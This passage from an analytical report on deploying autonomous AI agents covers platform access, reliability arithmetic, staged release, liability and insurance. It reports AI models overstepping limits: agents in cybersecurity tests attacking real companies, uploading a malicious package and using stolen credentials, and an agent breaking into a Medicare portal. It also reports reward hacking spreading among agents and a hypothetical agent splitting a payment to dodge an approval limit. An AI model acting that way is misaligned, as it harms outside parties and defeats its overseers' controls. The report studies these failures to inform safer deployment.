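The power to turn agents away could help large platforms keep out rivals. Amazon was building its own automated shopping tools when it sued, according to Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025). An agent that compares prices across many shops is useful to customers because it does not favour Amazon. If every large shop admitted only its own agent, people would need a different one for each, and a new company could not offer one that worked everywhere. The appeals court shared some of this concern, warning in its opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

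Amazon's supporters answer that a business must control who enters its systems. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports that argument, because a service under attack cannot wait for a court to decide whether an agent should have access. But Hugging Face responded to what the agents were doing, whereas Amazon had told Perplexity to stay away before Comet was released.

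Another reply is that customers can take their agents to another business. This is convincing for a hotel in a city with fifty others, but much less so for a platform that many sellers and customers feel they cannot do without.

A better rule would treat conditions on agents differently from bans. Any service could require agents to identify themselves, limit their request rates, ask for a person's confirmation and block an agent that misbehaves. A dominant platform would also have to apply the same conditions to its own agents as to everyone else's, and give a reason when it refused an agent. Amazon would keep nearly all the protection it says it needs, and Perplexity would have to stop hiding the Assistant. Amazon might still write conditions that look neutral but that only its own agent can meet, so someone would have to check for this.

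Chen and colleagues have built a tool that could do part of that checking. It requests the same page as an agent and as an ordinary browser at nearly the same moment, and accounts for how pages change between visits. In a controlled test, it found 97% of the planted differences and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of sites. A regulator could use something similar to see whether a shop shows rival agents higher prices or fewer products. Customers would be unlikely to notice this, because they see only the agent's summary of the page.

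The same scrutiny should apply to the intermediaries. If a few companies decide which agents most websites accept, one company's decision could shut a maker's agents out of much of the web. That concentration comes with the cheap, shared checks that would make identification worthwhile for small shops.

### Open-weight models and other countries

When someone runs an agent at home on an open-weight model, there is no separate deployer to receive a complaint and no developer who can switch the model off. The service can still use its other controls, such as a spending limit or a confirmation on the office manager's phone, because these do not depend on who made the model. Services would be wrong to treat such agents as suspect for running on open-weight models. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used a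 Chinese model running on its own machines to counter the July attack.

Borders weaken legal enforcement more than technical enforcement. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Existing rules can also conflict, so an agent that meets the EU's transparency requirements may break China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in New York, and a hotel in Lisbon has no reason to follow it.

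Contracts can apply across borders more easily than statutes can. A card network can set the same conditions for agent payments in Lisbon, Singapore and Chicago, and can refuse to serve a shop that ignores them. These conditions don't prevent harm that involves no payment. If an agent on a rented server abroad sends fake invitations that collect passwords, the mail provider can block the messages it recognises, but there may be nobody there to answer its report.

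## Conditions for deploying an agent

A hotel or a bank can turn an agent away, but the firm deploying it must first decide whether to let it act. The firm should do so only if four conditions hold: someone has tested the agent on this kind of task and found it reliable enough, the harm would be limited if it failed anyway, people can stop it and repair what it has done, and a person or organisation is accountable for the result.

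### How small errors add up

Even an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has many chances to go wrong in a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the task fail, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
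| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement, yet over 50 steps it cuts failures from 39% of tasks to 5%.

Real mistakes, however, are not independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people labelled every step of 2,620 agent runs as correct or incorrect. One wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. If the meeting agent misreads the dates, for example, the rooms, invitations and flights will all be for the wrong week.

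When mistakes cluster, the formula can overestimate how many tasks fail. Imagine 100 runs of 50 steps with 50 mistakes among them, an error rate of 1%. If the mistakes were scattered at random, they would spoil about 39 runs. If they came in clusters of five, they would spoil at most ten, but leave each of those in a much worse state. A tester should measure separately how often runs go wrong and how badly.

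The error rate may also change during a task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of long runs and 44% in the last third. Other researchers find that the rate falls, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites accounts in which it stays constant, rises or falls. According to one of the works it cites, the choice among these accounts barely affects estimates of which tasks agents complete half the time but affects every forecast of high reliability. METR's time horizon, which uses the 50% mark, is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent should be paying deposits.

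Agents can do better than the formula if they notice and correct their mistakes. In the labelled runs, they recovered after a first mistake only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs they never noticed it. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, recovering at that rate would raise the overall success rate from 61% to about 73%. The mistake must also be reversible. The meeting agent can rebook the rooms for the right week, but it can't get back a non-refundable deposit.

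### What tests found in late 2026

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable. The paper divides reliability into consistency across repeated attempts, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and severity of failure. Most published scores measure none of these directly.

Consistency is still a weakness of the best models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases and ran each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 47 tasks in at least one run, but on only 9 in all five. For GPT-6 Astra, the counts were 36 and 15. A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Opus. The meeting agent gets one attempt at paying the hotel, so its deployer should care more about the tasks a model gets right every time. *OpenGameEval*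 (2026), which tests programming in a game engine, found a similar gap, with success about 31 percentage points lower when all five attempts had to succeed instead of at least one.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tests robustness by comparing models on the same tasks with and without added hazards. The five best models on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were added. Retrying would not have recovered most of the lost tasks, because the models failed them on all four attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so a buyer who chose an agent by its clean score could easily choose the wrong one.

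The software company should therefore test the meeting agent with full hotels, broken booking pages and confirmations that arrive late. If the agent completes 300 realistic trial bookings without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the company could not practically run enough to rule out a disaster that happens once in a million bookings. If it changed the model, it would have to repeat most of the trials.

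### Reliable alone, unreliable in a group

Testing one agent may reveal little about how a group will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was faulty. Honest agents reported the faulty test or submitted correct code and accepted the failure. Cheating agents broke the instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

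When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents from the same model in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The instructions account for part of the jump from 7%, because teams had also read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. Adding one accepted cheat to the record still raised cheating from 44% to 96% in that model, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

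Rejecting cheats did not stop them from influencing other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. A deployer should probably remove rejected work from a shared record instead of just labelling it, because other agents can still learn a working method from it. Warnings from honest agents helped more. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2.

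In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. A travel company can't use these results to estimate how often its booking agents will copy one another's shortcuts.

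A good score for one agent is not enough evidence for deploying 200 that read each other's logs. If one booking agent splits a 900-euro payment in two to stay under an approval limit, and the shared log records both payments as successful, the tester needs to know what the other 199 do after reading the log. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work.

### Tiers and staged release

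Since tests can miss rare failures and group effects, a deployer also has to limit the damage a failure can do. It can do this with tiers of autonomy, which set whether the agent may take each kind of action alone, only with approval, or not at all. According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, Dayos uses such tiers for its IT agent and audits the least restricted tier every two weeks.

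A staged release limits the number of people and systems exposed while the deployer is still learning. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, released programming agents this way. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, only on low-risk systems, and without external tools. GovTech used the time to build central logging and monitoring, a safe way to connect approved tools, and tests against attacks. Before widening the release, it also fixed technical faults and reduced the burden on the people approving actions.

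Suppose a fault affects 2% of the meeting agent's tasks and wastes 500 euros each time. In a first stage of 100 tasks, the fault has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, and the expected loss is 1,000 euros. If the software company started with 10,000 tasks, the expected loss would be 100,000 euros. A fault that affects only one task in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first stage, so the size of a stage determines which faults it is likely to reveal.

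What the agent does in each stage matters as much. GovTech's first phase was sensible, but a trial without external tools provides little evidence about attacks that arrive through them. For the meeting agent, the software company might begin with draft bookings, move on to rooms with free cancellation, and allow deposits last. It should write down in advance what result would justify each step and what would send the agent back a stage, because otherwise it will probably base those decisions on deadlines.

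### Anthropic's test incidents

A limit does not protect anyone if it exists only in an agent's instructions. In 2026, Anthropic gave several Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

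Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises in which AI models attacked real systems. In one, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

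Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every route to the internet, or monitoring the logs live, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Neither measure is new or expensive. The models also ran without the safeguards included in public versions, because the tests were meant to measure everything they could do. That is a reasonable way to test, but it leaves the test's isolation as the main protection for outsiders, and nobody had checked that the isolation worked.

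In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised this view in September after rerunning parts of the exercises with altered evidence, concluding that the models had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real and had pursued their task despite the possible harm. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave against real targets.

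Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted area. Any reliability test can only cover situations that somebody thought of. More realistic tests would help, but realism often means more access to the outside world. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in the UK AI Security Institute's separate incident with Mythos 5 had given the model internet access on purpose. If a test needs the internet, the testers should block every address outside the exercise, then try to reach a forbidden one themselves before the model starts.

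All these people and companies suffered harm before any customer had used the model for that task. The four conditions should therefore apply to testing an agent as well as deploying it.

### The Medicare breach

Repair depends on the victim knowing about the harm. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

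| Period in 2026 | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew, but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news travelled from an inbox to the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials |

OpenAI missed the breach when it happened and found it later by reviewing billions of old test and training runs, so some delay was understandable. The 29 days before it sent notice are much harder to defend, because the portal's weakness stayed open throughout and anyone else could have used it. OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42 am to an address meant for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the weakness.

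The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, but Services Australia could not check this itself until someone told it to look. The prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October it admitted to Australian lawmakers that it had botched its response (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). OpenAI was also late to disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki, which it confirmed only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, Fortune, 2026).

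Anthropic notified its victims much faster. It identified its first three incidents on 24 July and told the organisations it could reach on 27 July. But it didn't detect the incidents any faster. The earliest of the three dated from April, and Anthropic found a fourth, from January, only in August, because its first search had missed some of the records. None of the organisations it reached had detected the intrusion either.

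A notification rule should give a company days rather than weeks from when it has good reason to believe that its agent entered someone else's system. The notice should go to a staffed security contact and describe only what the agent did. Explanations can come later, since Anthropic's own changed completely between July and September. Australia may be able to include such a rule in the dedicated AI safety legislation its government plans for 2027.

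### Liability and insurance

The proposal to hold someone accountable for every uncompensated direct harm is meant to give that party a reason to prevent it. Shavit and colleagues would ask who fell short of agreed good practice, which depends on the setting. More responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, but on the company when it sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool.

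Applied to the meeting, the approach might give these results:

| What went wrong | Who should probably pay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model confuses day and month, and the developer had not tested it | Developer | Only the developer could have caught it before it reached every product |
| Planted text redirects the deposit, and the agent could pay any account | Deployer | It could have restricted the recipients |
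| The office manager approves the wrong city after a clear prompt | User | She had the information and the time |
| Everyone follows good practice and the agent still books the wrong week | Unclear | Nobody fell short |

The last row shows a gap in the proposal. If responsibility depends on fault and nobody was at fault, the hotel or the invitee bears the loss. To ensure that somebody is always held responsible, as promised, the law should name a party that pays by default. This should be the deployer, because it chooses the model and the limits, keeps the records and can spread the cost over its customers. It could then recover money from the developer or the user under their contracts. But a small deployer may have little bargaining power against a large developer, so the law should also let victims claim directly from a developer whose model was defective.

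General law applies to autonomous agents even without a liability regime made for them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software in products sold after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The EU rules protect individuals against injury, damaged property and lost data, so a firm that lost a hotel deposit would have to rely on its contract instead.

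Existing law covers break-ins by agents less well, because hacking offences usually require a person who intended the access. OpenAI, for example, had asked its agent to research medical spending. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore treats unauthorised access by AI without human intervention as a new category of risk and examines how criminal and privacy law may apply.

Shavit and colleagues note that some scholars have proposed making the agent itself a legal person with compulsory insurance. The insurance would be useful, but legal personhood would add little because an agent has no money of its own to lose. Personhood could also let the people who chose the agent's limits avoid the consequences. Compulsory insurance for deployers would pay victims even if the deployer went bankrupt. If premiums were lower for companies with better tests and tighter limits, the insurance would also reward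 safety before anything went wrong.

Agents would be hard to insure because most rely on a few model families, so one fault could cause losses for many deployers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 500 deployers, each with 100,000 tasks a year, and one task in 1,000 causes a loss of 400 euros. The insurer can expect claims of 20 million euros a year, spread fairly evenly. If all 500 deployers use the same model and a bad update multiplies the error rate by 50 for one week, claims for that week alone come to about 19 million euros. The insurer would need large reserves or a cap on its total payments, and a cap would leave some victims unpaid.

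### Necessary, but not sufficient

None of the conditions is necessary for every action. An agent that compares hotel prices can be wrong quite often without hurting anyone, because the person booking will check the price first. The reliability an agent needs depends on the harm a failure could do. If it fails at a task with probability *q* and each failure causes harm *H*, the expected harm per task is *q* × *H*, and a deployer can lower it by reducing either *q* or *H*.

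For anything serious, limits on harm are necessary for now because nobody can show that an agent's worst failures are rare enough. In principle, very high reliability could also make up for the lack of a limit, as it does when people board aircraft. But airlines have a record of decades of flights, and an agent that has completed 3,000 trial bookings with a new model has nothing comparable.

Any task that lasts long enough for someone to intervene needs a way to stop the agent and repair any damage, since the estimates of *q* and *H* may both be wrong. This adds little for an action that takes effect at once and nobody can reverse, such as sending the directors' calendars to a stranger. Those actions need a stricter limit or a person's approval beforehand.

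An agent needs an answerable party when it can affect people who had no say in its use. Otherwise, the deployer can save money on tests while others bear the losses from the agent's failures. An answerable party is unnecessary when the only person at risk is the person who chose to take the risk, such as someone who lets an agent reorganise their own holiday photos.

Meeting all four conditions is not enough to justify deployment. An agent could meet them while reliably carrying out a small fraud for a user who has insurance. Someone still has to ask whether the task is lawful and whether the people it affects would have reason to object. Compensation also has limits, because money cannot make a leaked medical record private again. A group of 200 agents may fail the conditions even if each agent meets them, either because the agents copy one another, as in Vaid's experiments, or because 200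 small losses add up to a large one. The deployer therefore has to apply the conditions to the whole group.

### Competition

A manager might accept all of this and deploy anyway because a rival will. Shavit and colleagues list such adoption races among the indirect effects of agents. Suppose waiting three months for better tests would cost a company 100,000 euros in lost profit, while deploying now carries a 10% chance of an incident that does 2 million euros of damage. If the company would bear only 300,000 euros of that damage, its expected loss from deploying is 30,000 euros, so it will deploy. If it had to bear the full 2 million, its expected loss would be 200,000 euros, so it would wait.

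Competition makes it more expensive for one company to meet the conditions alone, but it does not change how much harm an untested agent does. The objection about competition is therefore a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but it does not show that the conditions are too strict. Liability and compulsory insurance change the incentives for every competitor at once.

Staged release also reduces the income a company loses by waiting. The software company can sell price comparisons and draft invitations today and hold back the deposit feature until it has the evidence. Some customers will prefer a supplier that can show them its test results, because doubts about reliability are one reason organisations hesitate to adopt agents.

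This works less well for the companies that develop the models, where a few months' lead may be worth billions and the worst damage could exceed what any company or insurer could pay. Anthropic cites its test incidents as one reason to support a coordinated, verifiable way to pace the development of the most capable AI. A leading developer may benefit from rules that slow its rivals, so governments should not let such companies write them. But the argument for coordination is sound, because a developer that delays a model on its own to fix its tests cannot be sure that others will do the same.
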